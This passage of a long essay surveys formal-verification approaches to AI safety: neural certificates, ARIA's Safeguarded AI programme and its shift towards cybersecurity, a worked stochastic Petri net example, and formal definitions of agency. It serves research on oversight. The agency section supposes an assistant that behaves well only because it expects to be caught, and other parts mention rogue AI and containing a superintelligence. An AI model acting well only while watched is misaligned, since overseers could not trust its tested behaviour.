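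Recent work has not much increased the size of the systems that can be certified. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks, so it uses a technique that needs less computation and gives guaranteed outer bounds on a network's outputs. *LLM2Cert* (2026) has language models write the certificates, and solvers or the proof assistant Lean check them. Its benchmark includes many small systems with two to four state variables. Better language models will probably find certificates faster, but the solver still has to check them, and in Giacobbe and colleagues' tests checking took longer than training in 97% of tasks.

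### From the algebra to a tool

Capucci and Myers's 2026 paper develops the algebra and leaves practical implementation to later work. By October 2026 nobody appears to have published a program that uses their rules to verify a system. Most of the pieces exist separately. Monir and colleagues can compute limits for the parts, neural certificates can cover small components, and solvers can check the wiring conditions. Someone would have to combine them and show that the result can verify a system that existing assume-guarantee tools can't.

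Components that learn add another difficulty. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes verifying each component locally and then checking that the guarantees of some satisfy the assumptions of others. It adds that this is not enough if the interface between two components fails to preserve the meaning of what passes through it. Suppose a neural network reads a camera and tells a car's brakes how far away the nearest pedestrian is. A guarantee that its output is always between 0 and 200 metres is easy to prove but doesn't protect the pedestrian, because the distance could still be wrong. Stating a guarantee that the distance is right requires a model of the street, the light and the camera.

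## What the Safeguarded AI programme built and how its rationale changed

The Safeguarded AI programme is a £59 million attempt to build the models and proofs that such guarantees need, so it is the best available test of the world-model route. ARIA began the work in mid-2024 and plans to finish at the end of 2027. By May 2026 it had cancelled one of the programme's three strands, redirected another towards cybersecurity, replaced the director and dropped its original explanation of how verified AI would reduce the danger.

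### The plan in 2024

Dalrymple organised the plan around three sceptical claims that he hoped to refute. The first was that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. In response, the scaffolding strand would build a tool that let experts who aren't mathematicians, such as grid engineers and epidemiologists, write models and specifications. The second was that training an AI system to satisfy such a specification would never be worthwhile. The machine-learning strand would therefore produce a learned controller, tested in simulation, with a verified limit on its chance of failure that still outperformed controllers without one. The third was that businesses would ignore verified systems and buy ordinary AI, so the applications strand had to end with an organisation that kept a verified system running in production.

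The category theory was part of the scaffolding strand. Engineers describe systems in many mathematical languages, including differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets, which track how events use up and produce resources. Choosing one would limit what anybody could model. Ammann explains that category theory might help because all of these descriptions are diagrams in the category theorist's sense, meaning objects related under definite rules, so one framework might hold them all. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, including Myers's on joining systems, Giacobbe's on supermartingale certificates, and others on string diagrams and probabilistic programs. Together they were supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates.

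Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would then create a worldwide scientific consensus that it was feasible to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and that such systems could one day defend humanity against rogue AI. He hoped researchers would also accept that getting there would take less than 15 years and that the work would yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. He used a simple game to argue that the main players in AI would then have reason to agree to this restriction.

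In the game, each player decides whether to commit to the slow, guaranteed path. If that path takes more than about 25 years, nobody wants even a universal agreement. If it takes between 14 and 25, everyone would be better off with an agreement, but each player gains by breaking it, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Below about 14 years the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by keeping the agreement as long as the others do. Dalrymple guessed that people in 2024 expected the path to take 30 years and deliver 3% of the value. He thought a successful programme could move those perceptions to 13 years and 6%, and that the truth would be about 10 years and 20%.

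These figures are guesses, and 13 years is only just inside the favourable region. A stag hunt also has a second stable outcome, in which nobody cooperates because nobody expects the others to. Better perceptions would therefore make an agreement possible but would not be enough to produce one. The programme's means of bringing one about were modest: joint workshops, research visits and information-sharing with similar agencies abroad.

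Adoption was the weakest of the four links in this plan. The technical strands had a reasonable chance of producing a result, and Dalrymple chose domains that would help with transfer. He wanted problems that come in a range of sizes, from trivial to beyond anything practical today, and that operators already handle in some way, which would give a baseline to beat. One willing company would have been enough for the demonstration, but all the powerful developers had to adopt the method for it to have its effect on risk. If they had, the last link would have been strong.

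### The change of November 2025

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning strand, and had paid up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of them. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls the officer's reply: "What if we just stop it right now?" They did, and ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling, as the scaffolding was now called.

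His reason was that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He therefore expected AI companies to develop many of the capabilities he needed by default, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. This argument concerns the effect link, because the strand might well have produced its result, but the world would probably have had something similar without it.

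The theory strand changed too, according to John Baez's Azimuth blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), published eight days before ARIA's interview. Myers had been responsible for integrating the formalisms of many teams, which Baez thought would be a huge job. Baez wrote that ARIA had now kept only a few teams on the main project and left the rest free to work on whatever they liked. The main project still had three parts: a "categorical core" of software for programming with category theory; the double operadic theory that Myers and Libkind had developed for joining systems; and example applications, including coloured Petri nets.

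Baez was not involved and apologised in advance for errors. ARIA's list marks 15 of the 22 projects as active and seven as closed, which suggests a milder change than his account does. Both can be true, since a team can keep its grant after its work stops contributing to the joint framework. The labels are also a poor guide to who stayed. Jade Master's first project is marked closed, but she went on to lead the work on Petri nets. It seems clear that the programme stopped trying to merge many approaches and committed to one, which made finishing more likely but left less to fall back on if the chosen framework proves awkward.

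ARIA then dropped the planned second phase, which was to develop applications in physical industries, but let existing projects finish. Those applications were meant to demonstrate a way to offer customers AI with far less risk than a general chatbot. According to ARIA, events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. If anyone can use a dangerous model anyway, offering a safer product alongside it removes little of the danger.

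### Why Dalrymple gave up on coordination

In spring 2026 Ammann took over as programme director, and Dalrymple, who had served almost three years, became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal, because its directors usually have three-year terms. Dalrymple's view of the programme's purpose had also changed by then.

On The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled estimating in 2022 that the technology would take five to ten years, while a critic, Connor Leahy, put it at 30 to 60. He now thinks even five years was too long, because a strategy for avoiding dangerous superintelligence would already have to be ready. He still believes engineers could contain a superintelligence for decades and extract useful work from it, but he sees politics as the obstacle.

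Dalrymple pointed to a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Limits on chips might have given China a reason to accept a slowdown. His argument holds even if the effort fails, as long as China's leaders have good reason to think it will succeed. He also thinks that perceived risk has fallen since about 2024, so some companies and governments would rather race than have everybody slow down. An agreement between the United States and China to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations still seems feasible to him, because both sides could go on competing in military and economic uses.

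He replaces the consensus with a coalition of aligned AI systems. He expects rogue AI to appear, but he also expects many aligned systems, which could defend against it if they could trust one another. Verification tools would let them prove things to each other and build software and equipment that others can rely on.

The original plan needed no trust in the AI behind the gate. The coalition needs many AI systems that people can trust, and formal tools cannot supply those. Partly successful alignment would not defeat the argument, because a proof checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. But a person or a system still has to decide what to prove and whether to act on the result. Ammann acknowledges a version of this problem. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, since how much AI can help with formal methods depends partly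 on how reliable and aligned it is.

### The 2026 thesis

Ammann's May 2026 thesis starts from a different problem, which is that AI agents write software faster than anyone can check it. She expects the same to happen in science, engineering and decision-making. She wants an open-source toolkit that lets fleets of agents produce formally verified work, so that society becomes harder to attack and recovers better from failures. She also says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

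This plan could bring benefits in three ways. The funded projects would produce verified systems that real users can compare with existing ones. Other researchers and companies would build on the toolkit after the programme ends, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from them. Working examples would also change what engineers and regulators think is possible. That last hope dates from 2024, but it no longer depends on everyone changing their behaviour together.

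Cybersecurity comes first, and Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now need this protection because they use the internet where they once had dedicated wires. A decade earlier, a project by the American defence research agency DARPA had shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. The effort needed to verify software has usually scaled poorly with its size, but AI might change that. Feedback also comes faster in information technology than in heavy industry. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

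After the shift, Ammann still backs categorical foundations and compares her most ambitious goal to the relational model of 1970, the mathematical idea that led to SQL databases. But the framework's main attraction is that it can combine discrete software with physical processes and chance. Much of the verification of ordinary software needs only the discrete part, for which mature tools already exist. Ammann describes the applications strand as applying current capability, so all eight projects could succeed without testing the new mathematics.

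### The theory document and the software

Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were due to publish the main theory document in September 2026. Baez gave its length as 300 pages, and Dalrymple described it as the mathematics needed for large world models that span several scales and combine different kinds of modelling. It is unclear whether they met the date, so the programme can't yet be credited with the promised theorems. The published foundation consists of papers such as those by Libkind and Myers and by Capucci and Myers, which mostly leave random systems to later work.

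Kolm, a database for proofs, is the least mature of the programme's software. Today's proof tools suit a few human authors, but Dalrymple expects large numbers of AI agents to work together on one enormous proof. Kolm is meant to check each piece as agents add it. It is also meant to accept proofs that Lean has already checked, and to let Lean users call on it. When Dalrymple spoke to The Cognitive Revolution in 2026, programmers had only started to write Kolm, and he said there was nothing for world modelling that anyone could try yet.

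Amar Hadzihasanovic's alifib, which he describes in ARIA's programme notebook, is much further along. It is a programming language and proof assistant in which every program is a diagram. In one small example, a rule turns "ab" into "ba" wherever it occurs. Starting from abab, a user can apply the rule to get baab, then baba, then bbaa. The system records these three steps as a single diagram one dimension higher than the words, with abab along one edge and bbaa along the other. The diagram is itself data, so a user can inspect it, store it or build it into a larger proof.

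This is useful because a conventional proof certifies a program, but people must still trust a compiler and a machine to run it as written. In alifib, a small checker verifies each step of the run. The language has a working interpreter, a browser version that needs no installation, and an interface for AI agents, whose proposals go through the same checker as a person's. A paper on the language is under review. Hadzihasanovic's examples are word puzzles, binary arithmetic and proofs in category theory, not physical systems such as a power grid.

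CatColab, from the Topos Institute, lets people build formal models together. Ammann lists it only in her thesis's further reading, not as a product of the programme, so it is best counted as related work. The most usable tool for modelling physical systems is Petrinaut, an open-source editor and simulator that runs in a browser. HASH, a start-up that leads the programme's work on how people and AI interact, developed it for a specific kind of model.

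### Building a stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net

A Petri net is a drawing of a process. Circles (places) hold tokens, and boxes (transitions) fire by taking tokens from some places and putting tokens in others. A transition can fire only when the places that feed it hold enough tokens. ARIA's (2026) notebook post *SDCPNs: A Common Language for Complex Systems* develops an example in which a supplier refills customers' tanks of liquid gas. A smaller version with one nitrogen tank and one tanker is enough to show each step.

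The tank has room for 54 units. At the start, a place for liquid holds 42 tokens, a place for empty space holds 12, and a place for a tanker at the depot holds one. When the customer uses a unit or a unit boils off, a token moves from liquid to space. The dispatch transition sends the tanker out only when the space holds at least 39 tokens, meaning 15 or fewer units are left. Delivery moves 12 tokens from space to liquid and returns the tanker.

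The liquid level takes one of 55 values and the tanker is either at the depot or on the road, so the net has at most 110 states. A computer can list every state the net can reach. The list proves that the level never rises above the initial 42, whatever order events happen in, so the relief valve never has to open. The same method can also reveal a bad rule. Suppose the supplier sends a tanker after every 8 units the customer uses and ignores boil-off. If the last of the liquid boils away when the customer has used 5 units since the previous order, the count can never reach 8. Nothing in the net can fire again, and the production line stays shut.

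A plain net has no clock, so it can't show whether the tanker arrives in time. The next step gives each transition a random waiting time. In ARIA's example the customer uses 0.80 units an hour on average, 0.16 units an hour boil off, and the journey takes six hours on average. The common choice is an exponential distribution, under which an event is no more likely to be about to happen after a long wait than after a short one. Once the tanker has left, the chance that the next event is the loss of a unit, and not the delivery, is then

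0.96 / (0.96 + 1/6) ≈ 0.852.

The tank runs dry if this happens 15 times in a row, which has a probability of 0.852¹⁵, or about 9%.

That would be one refill in eleven, which is far too pessimistic because tanker journey times don't vary that much. Under the exponential distribution, some journeys take a few minutes and nearly 2% take more than a day. If every journey took exactly six hours, the chance of running dry would be about one in a thousand. The two versions have the same diagram and the same averages, but their chances of running dry differ by a factor of nearly a hundred.

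Modelling journeys better requires tokens that carry data, called coloured tokens in Petri net research. In ARIA's version, a tanker's token records which gas it holds, and a condition on dispatch stops the supplier from sending nitrogen to a customer who needs oxygen. With two nitrogen tankers, one oxygen tanker and three customers, converting one nitrogen tanker to oxygen can end the oxygen customer's shortages. In the small net, the token can carry r, the number of hours left in the journey.

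The data can also change while a token stays where it is. Replace the tank's 54 tokens with a single token that carries the level L, and let

dL/dt = −0.96 and dr/dt = −1.

Delivery fires when r reaches 0. At dispatch, r gets a random starting value from a lognormal distribution, which makes very short journeys rare but allows long delays. From a level of 15, the liquid lasts 15/0.96, or 15.6 hours, so the tank runs dry only if the journey takes longer. If the median journey takes six hours and the logarithm of the journey time has a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of running dry is about one in 1,400. The chance rises to about one in 36 if the standard deviation is 0.5. Finding out which value is right requires the supplier's records.

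The last step adds noise, for example because the customer's demand fluctuates:

dL = −0.96 dt + σ dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, a path that jitters at random, and σ sets the size of the jitter. If σ is 1, the level six hours after dispatch is 9.2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The net now has random timing and tokens whose data drifts and jitters, which makes it a *stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net*, or SDCPN.

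Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed these nets at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure in tests. The Safeguarded AI programme has a similar problem, but a neural network may take the place of the air traffic controller.

Each step makes the net more realistic but weakens what anyone can prove about it. Once L can be any real number, no computer can list all the states, so the checks that worked on the plain net no longer apply directly. ARIA's post of 3 September 2026 describes formal guarantees for models with continuous states and random dynamics as an open research problem. The small net without noise could be worked out by hand because the journey was its only random quantity. By contrast, ARIA's model of a truck fleet has eight trucks, each with 19 numbers on its token, and three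 kinds of wear that advance at different speeds on motorways, in cities and in the mountains.

For models of that size, users of Petrinaut rely on random sampling. Ordinary sampling needs billions of runs to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure, although techniques that exploit the structure of the net can reduce that number. Master's team, which had £279,000 from ARIA, supplied a first method for checking nets by sampling, and Petrinaut now includes it. Her project page, Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, describes the nets as categorical and compositional, but the theorems that would use composition to control the explosion of states are among her next steps. For now, Petrinaut users get a useful estimate with clearly stated assumptions, but not yet a certificate.

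### What the applications have reported

HASH's supply-chain project has the fullest public record. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of models and picked out the most promising uses. HASH reports that it is working with chemical and biopharmaceutical companies on pilots. Dei Vilkinsons, who runs the company, puts Europe's waste from vaccines that get too warm or too cold at an estimated €4 billion a year. Neither he nor ARIA gives a figure for any reduction in waste, shortages or costs from the project.

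Vilkinsons, in ARIA's notebook, shows what a specification could look like. A vaccine shipment is late and its container is warming towards the permitted limit. The AI may let the shipment continue, move it to cold storage, change the route or send replacement stock, and it tries to minimise waste, delay, cost and the risk of shortages. It must never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment, or take stock from a higher-priority destination to supply a lower-priority one. A verifier would certify that the AI follows these rules, with some small probability of failure.

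These rules are much easier to write than a definition of harm, which supports Dalrymple's choice of domain. But the first rule depends on the temperature sensor, and somebody has to set the priorities. Vilkinsons also lists a rule that the AI must never choose an action that makes overheating more likely. Taken literally, this rule could forbid a slightly warmer route that gets a scarce vaccine to patients in time. The interviews are useful partly because industry experts can spot that kind of mistake.

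The other published models are demonstrations. One follows batches of wafers through a chip factory, with 28 steps on 16 machine chambers, and includes wear, contamination and staff shortages. According to ARIA's notebook, the model's simplifications make its output figures lower than a real factory's, but its comparisons between maintenance policies should hold. The notebook doesn't check any of its models against a real operator's records. The demonstrations support the claim that engineers can write such systems in one language, but they don't test whether the models' results transfer to real operations.

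### The weakest link in the new plan

Adoption is easier under the 2026 thesis than under the original plan, because a water company can install a verified firewall without waiting for the US and China to reach an agreement. The company still needs a reason to trust the proof. Ammann points out that a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it, and the programme also funds work on this problem.

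The effect on risk is now the weakest part of the argument, partly because a firewall protects against only one route of attack. Someone with a stolen password may still get in, and dangerous AI can do harm without hacking. Dalrymple thinks defenders can win more easily in cybersecurity than in biology, where he looks to protective equipment and air gaps instead.

The larger doubt is how much of this would happen without the programme. Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning strand because AI companies would develop those capabilities anyway, and the same reasoning applies to much of the tooling. As models get better at proving software correct in Lean and similar systems, people will verify more firewalls whether or not ARIA's toolkit exists. Releasing the toolkit might speed this up, since he expects AI companies to train on its problems, but the effect would be hard to measure.

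The toolkit is more likely to help with physical and random systems like the nitrogen tank, because existing proof tools handle them less well. For these systems, the obstacle is still getting the result, and little time remains. Dalrymple expects the first useful tools at the end of 2027, about when the programme closes, and Master is already looking for money to continue her work after that.

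## Formal definitions of agency and what they could be used for

A verifier can approve a delivery schedule for liquid nitrogen if it meets a specification, whether or not the AI that wrote it had a goal of its own. But nobody can write a specification for everything a general AI assistant might do, so its overseers would also like to know what it is trying to bring about. Formal definitions of agency are an attempt to determine this mathematically.

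Researchers would start from an exact definition of an agent and use it to prove what every agent must be like, for example that it must contain a model of its surroundings. They would then turn the definition into a test that shows whether a given AI system is an agent and which goal it pursues. Developers could then remove a goal they didn't intend, or supervise the system more closely. In terms of the four links, the definition and theorems would be the result, and a test that works on trained networks would establish transfer. Adoption would mean that developers run the test before they release a model. The effect on risk would depend on whether the test found dangerous goals that ordinary testing missed.

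### Objectives that modellers choose

In categorical cybernetics, an agent is a controller attached to a parametrised lens, together with an objective. For example, a thermostat's setting is "on" or "off", and its feedback is the resulting temperature. A modeller might count a setting as good if it brings the room closer to 20 degrees, and anyone can then check whether the thermostat chooses good settings.

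Someone else could count a setting as good if it wastes electricity. The diagram would be just as valid, although the thermostat would do badly by that standard. This is why Capucci and colleagues described agency as a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. The definition suits a designer who already knows what a controller is for, but it gives an overseer no way to find out what a trained network is for.

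### States that an observer can read as beliefs

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask which beliefs an observer could consistently attribute to a given machine. For example, a counter starts at zero, goes up by one when a coin lands heads and goes down by one when it lands tails. An observer assumes that the coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and that both are equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, each head triples the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail divides them by three. The observer can therefore read a count of 2 as odds of 9 to 1, or 90% confidence. Another head moves the counter to 3 and the odds to 27 to 1. This interpretation is consistent because the count matches the updated odds after any sequence of flips.

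In general, an *interpretation map* ψ assigns to each state m of the machine a probability distribution over the states h of a hidden world. A model κ gives the probability that the hidden world moves from h to h′ and sends the machine an input i. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine goes from m to m′ on receiving i,

ψ(h′|m′) = Σₕ κ(h′, i|h) ψ(h|m) / Σₕ,ₕ″ κ(h″, i|h) ψ(h|m).

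The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. The condition concerns only the machine, so its beliefs can be consistent but false. The counter would work the same way if there were no coin and someone chose its inputs by hand.

A machine with beliefs is not yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, let the hidden world respond to the machine's output and attached a reward to each combination of hidden state and action. This gives a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the usual description of a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of what is going on. The best policy for such a problem, π*, specifies an action for each belief. The machine solves the problem if its interpretation is consistent and its output ω satisfies

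ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

in every state. Biehl and Virgo call the pair of machine and problem an agent. The counter belongs to such a pair if it outputs "heads" when the count is above zero and "tails" otherwise, and the imagined reward is a point for each correct guess about the next flip.

As a less simple instance of the definition, Biehl and Virgo built a machine from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability of one of two hidden conditions, and its output changes from 1 to 2 when the state reaches 0.1188. They list the numbers attached to the actions as rewards, but the machine's choices are optimal only if these are costs to be minimised, as in the title of Sondik's paper. The slip is harmless, but it illustrates how much the machine's agency depends on the problem the observer supplies, since the same machine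 does well or badly depending on whether the numbers are read as costs or rewards.

Virgo and colleagues write these conditions in the notation of category theory, but their interpretations are simpler than lenses because nothing travels backwards. They conjecture that interpreting a machine that revises its beliefs about the past would require a lens-like structure.

Even simple controllers can be interpreted as having beliefs. In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved a different version, that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task, even a thermostat, as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects the same kind of interpretation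 to a principle from control engineering, that a controller has to reproduce the dynamics of the disturbances it corrects.

### Options laid out in a matrix

Scott Garrabrant, one of the organisers of the 2021 summit, developed an account of agents that doesn't refer to beliefs or goals. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) presents it mainly in terms of matrices. A frame has a set A of things the agent could do, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a rule that combines one of each into an outcome. For a heater that can only stay on or stay off, the frame consists of the first two rows below. If the heater can also respond to the weather, the frame includes all four rows.

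| | Mild day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | too hot | comfortable |
| Always off | comfortable | too cold |
| On only if cold | comfortable | comfortable |
| On only if mild | too hot | too cold |

An agent can ensure an outcome if some row contains that outcome in every column. The heater can't ensure comfort with two rows, but it can with four. The matrix therefore shows what an agent gains by observing, even when the agent's goals are unspecified.

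Category theory comes in when one compares frames. An arrow from a frame with options A and environments E to a frame with options B and environments F is a pair of maps, g from A to B and h from F back to E, such that

g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f),

where the two symbols stand for the two rules of combination. Such an arrow has a useful consequence. If option a gives some outcome in every environment of the first frame, then g(a) gives it in every environment of the second, because each of those results equals one from the first frame. The second agent can therefore ensure everything that the first can. There is an arrow of this kind from the two-row heater to the four-row heater.

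This theorem is small, but it is about what agents can do and doesn't depend on an observer's guess at their motives. Its limitation is that somebody has to choose the rows. A real thermostat runs a fixed program, so one could say that it has only the third row and that its designer had the four options.

### A thermostat, a rock, a lookup table and a company

Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent. Formal definitions make it possible to see exactly which systems each definition would count as an agent, though they don't settle the disagreement.

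| | Controller with an objective | States as beliefs, outputs optimal | Cartesian frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, once a modeller names an objective | Yes, if it never makes random errors | One row or four, as the modeller decides |
| Rock | Yes, with a single option | Yes, for any goal at all | One row |
| Lookup table | Yes, though its author may be the better candidate | Yes | One row, or one for each possible table |
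| Company | One player or many joined together | Only if someone can draw its boundary and remove the chance | A different frame for each choice of boundary |

The earlier thermostat, with its thresholds of 18 and 21 degrees, is an agent under the belief definition because an observer can interpret its states as beliefs and its outputs as optimal given those beliefs. "On" can be read as certainty that the last extreme reading was cold, and "off" as certainty that it was hot. Each reading updates these beliefs correctly. The outputs are optimal if the imagined reward is one point for heating after a cold extreme and one point for not heating after a hot one.

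The same trick works for every deterministic machine. The hidden world is a copy of the machine's own states, each state represents certainty that the copy is in that same state, and the rewarded output is the one the machine gives there. A lookup table that lists a response to every possible history of inputs therefore qualifies. So does a rock, which has one state and one output. It solves every problem that offers it a single action, whatever the rewards, because the only available action is always the best one.

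The definition excludes the wrong machines. Suppose the thermostat has a one in a million chance at each step of ending up in the wrong setting. After the same reading, it could then be either on or off. Bayes' rule gives only one new belief for that reading, so "on" and "off" must stand for the same belief, and the best policy would give both the same output. Their outputs differ, so the thermostat no longer counts as an agent, while the rock still does. More generally, Virgo and colleagues show that a finite machine can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible. One could repair the example by treating the source of the error as another input, but we rarely know every source of noise in a real system. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge this limitation. They require exact updating to keep the concepts simple and don't claim that it describes living things.

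Before applying a definition of agency to a company, we have to decide where the company ends. Biehl and Virgo assume that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings, but a company with contractors and subsidiaries has several reasonable boundaries. Cartesian frames and lenses handle this better because both can describe the board as one agent and the whole company as another, and relate the two.

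Other recent definitions are stricter. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent as a part of a system that keeps itself going and has a boundary through which its different actions lead to different futures outside. A rock persists but has no alternative actions, so it presumably wouldn't qualify. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires goals, memory and a "policy generator" that produces new ways of acting, whereas an ordinary program has only one. That excludes the rock, the thermostat and probably the lookup table. This definition works for software in which a user types in the goal, but the overseer of a trained network doesn't know where the goal is, if there is one.

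### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

The observer invents the hidden world and the rewards, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo examined in a pair of papers whether a system's behaviour would rule out most of the possible choices. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) ignores a system's internal states and assumes that a theorist knows how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist then imagines a *teleo-environment*, a world for the system to act in that also has an event called success. The system counts as acting for that goal if no other behaviour would give a higher probability of at least one success.

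Every system behaves optimally for some teleo-environment. For instance, if success can never happen, all behaviour is equally good. A stricter test would rule out such empty goals by requiring a goal for which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues proved that such a goal exists exactly when the system's behaviour is deterministic.

One direction of the proof is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a script records what the system does after every history, and the world sends the system inputs at random. At each step where the system follows the script, it has a 50% chance of success. Once it departs from the script, it can no longer succeed. A system that always follows the script will eventually succeed with probability 1, while one that departs from it at the fourth step has had three chances and succeeds with probability 7/8. The scripted behaviour is therefore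 the only optimal one. The same argument works whether the script describes a thermostat, a broken thermostat or a chess program.

McGregor and colleagues call this a no-go theorem of a sort, because it blocks the hope of recognising agents by a special kind of behaviour. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they question whether agents can be distinguished in this way even in principle. The theorem shows only that optimality for some goal or other is too weak a condition for identifying agents, so talk of goals may still be useful.

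One system can also have two goals that nobody could achieve together. In one world, the room warms by a degree at each step when the heater is on and cools by a degree when it is off, and success means a temperature between 18 and 21. The thermostat succeeds with certainty. In another world, the heater cools the room when on, the room warms when it is off, and success means a temperature below 5 or above 35. The thermostat again succeeds with certainty, because it turns the heater on when the room is cold and so makes it colder. Since it is optimal in both worlds, an observer can interpret it as wanting a comfortable temperature and understanding heaters, or as wanting extreme temperatures and believing that heaters cool rooms.

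If the theorist knows the system's whole behaviour, it doesn't matter which reading is right, because both predict the same output for every input. It matters for AI because overseers see only a sample of the behaviour, and because the system may later learn something that changes what it does. An assistant might behave well because it aims to help, or because it has another aim and expects to be caught if it acts on it. Both readings fit every test it has taken, but they predict different behaviour once it stops expecting to be caught.

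### Ways to rule out bad readings

People rule out the backwards thermostat at once because they know what heaters do and why people buy thermostats. Virgo and colleagues allow for this kind of evidence, such as what a device's designer intended or what evolution selected for. It is less useful for trained networks, where the danger is that training may produce something the developer did not intend.

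Another approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *intentional stance* inspired all this work. He holds that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour better than a physical description does. A goal that merely repeats the script fails this test because it predicts nothing new. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks this test, so it can identify the goals consistent with a system's behaviour but can't rank them.

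They suspect that the answer is *bounded rationality*, which means comparing a system only with others that have the same limits, for example on memory. In a simple form of a known problem, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always exiting fails, and so does never exiting. A driver without memory does best by exiting with probability one half each time, which succeeds a quarter of the time. So a random behaviour can be the single best one among forgetful drivers, though never among all drivers. Such limits change which behaviour a goal explains, but they don't yet rule out empty goals, because in a world where success is impossible, all forgetful drivers still do equally well.

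The framework contains one theorem about how an agent's beliefs must change. If a system is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after it acts and receives an input it is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that success has not happened yet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system has already succeeded, in which case only action A could bring another success, and a 10% chance that it hasn't, in which case only action B could bring one. Since it needs to succeed only once, it should choose B. An observer who inferred its beliefs from this choice alone would think it was sure it had not yet succeeded. Inferring an AI's beliefs from its actions can therefore mislead, because the system's goal affects the beliefs that its actions seem to reveal.

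### The frameworks of 2026

Several groups published category-theoretic descriptions of AI agents in 2026, which could in principle provide the missing theorems. The most ambitious, *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026), describes an architecture by the ways its modules may join, the kinds of knowledge it may hold, and the constraints on both. One of its examples is a doctor who always observes, decides, acts and evaluates, but whose knowledge of diseases becomes more refined. A concrete agent is an interpretation of the architecture that assigns an actual computation to each part and respects the constraints.

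De los Riscos and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning, a causal version of it, and other designs. The theorems in their appendix are about how the framework composes and what it can express. These could help translate a guarantee from one design to another, but they don't help to decide whether a trained network is an agent, because the paper defines an agent as an implementation of an agent architecture. The paper is a first step that concentrates on architectures and describes agents only briefly. *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (2026) goes further towards a definition of an agent by joining a category that describes a mind to a description of a body, but it calls these constructions preliminary.

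*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) treats a transformer as a collection of labelled operations, such as word embedding and layer normalisation, together with the order they must follow. An arrow between two transformers must preserve the labels and the order. Unless the labels include the weights, a transformer is the same object before and after training, so no theorem about these objects could distinguish a helpful model from a dangerous one. Much of the paper's groundwork consists of standard definitions and results from earlier work.

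*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) has a similar limitation by design. It describes an agent's capability by its interface, meaning the outputs it can give and the inputs it can then receive, written as a polynomial with one term for each output. This helps engineers connect software agents, but two systems with the same interface can pursue opposite goals, much as two networks with the same structure can compute a sum or its parity. These four papers use category theory as a shared language for designs, but they do not advance the question of which goal a system has beyond the 2022 work.

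### What an agent with many goals has to know

The strongest theorem about what agents must be like comes from outside category theory. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examines whether a system can pursue many goals well without having learned how its environment works. The paper avoids the problem of trivial readings by assuming that the environment is fixed and real, that the experimenter gives the agent its goals, and that being an agent means doing well at them.

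The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities P that an action leads from one state to another don't change over time. The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out every transition probability with an error of at most

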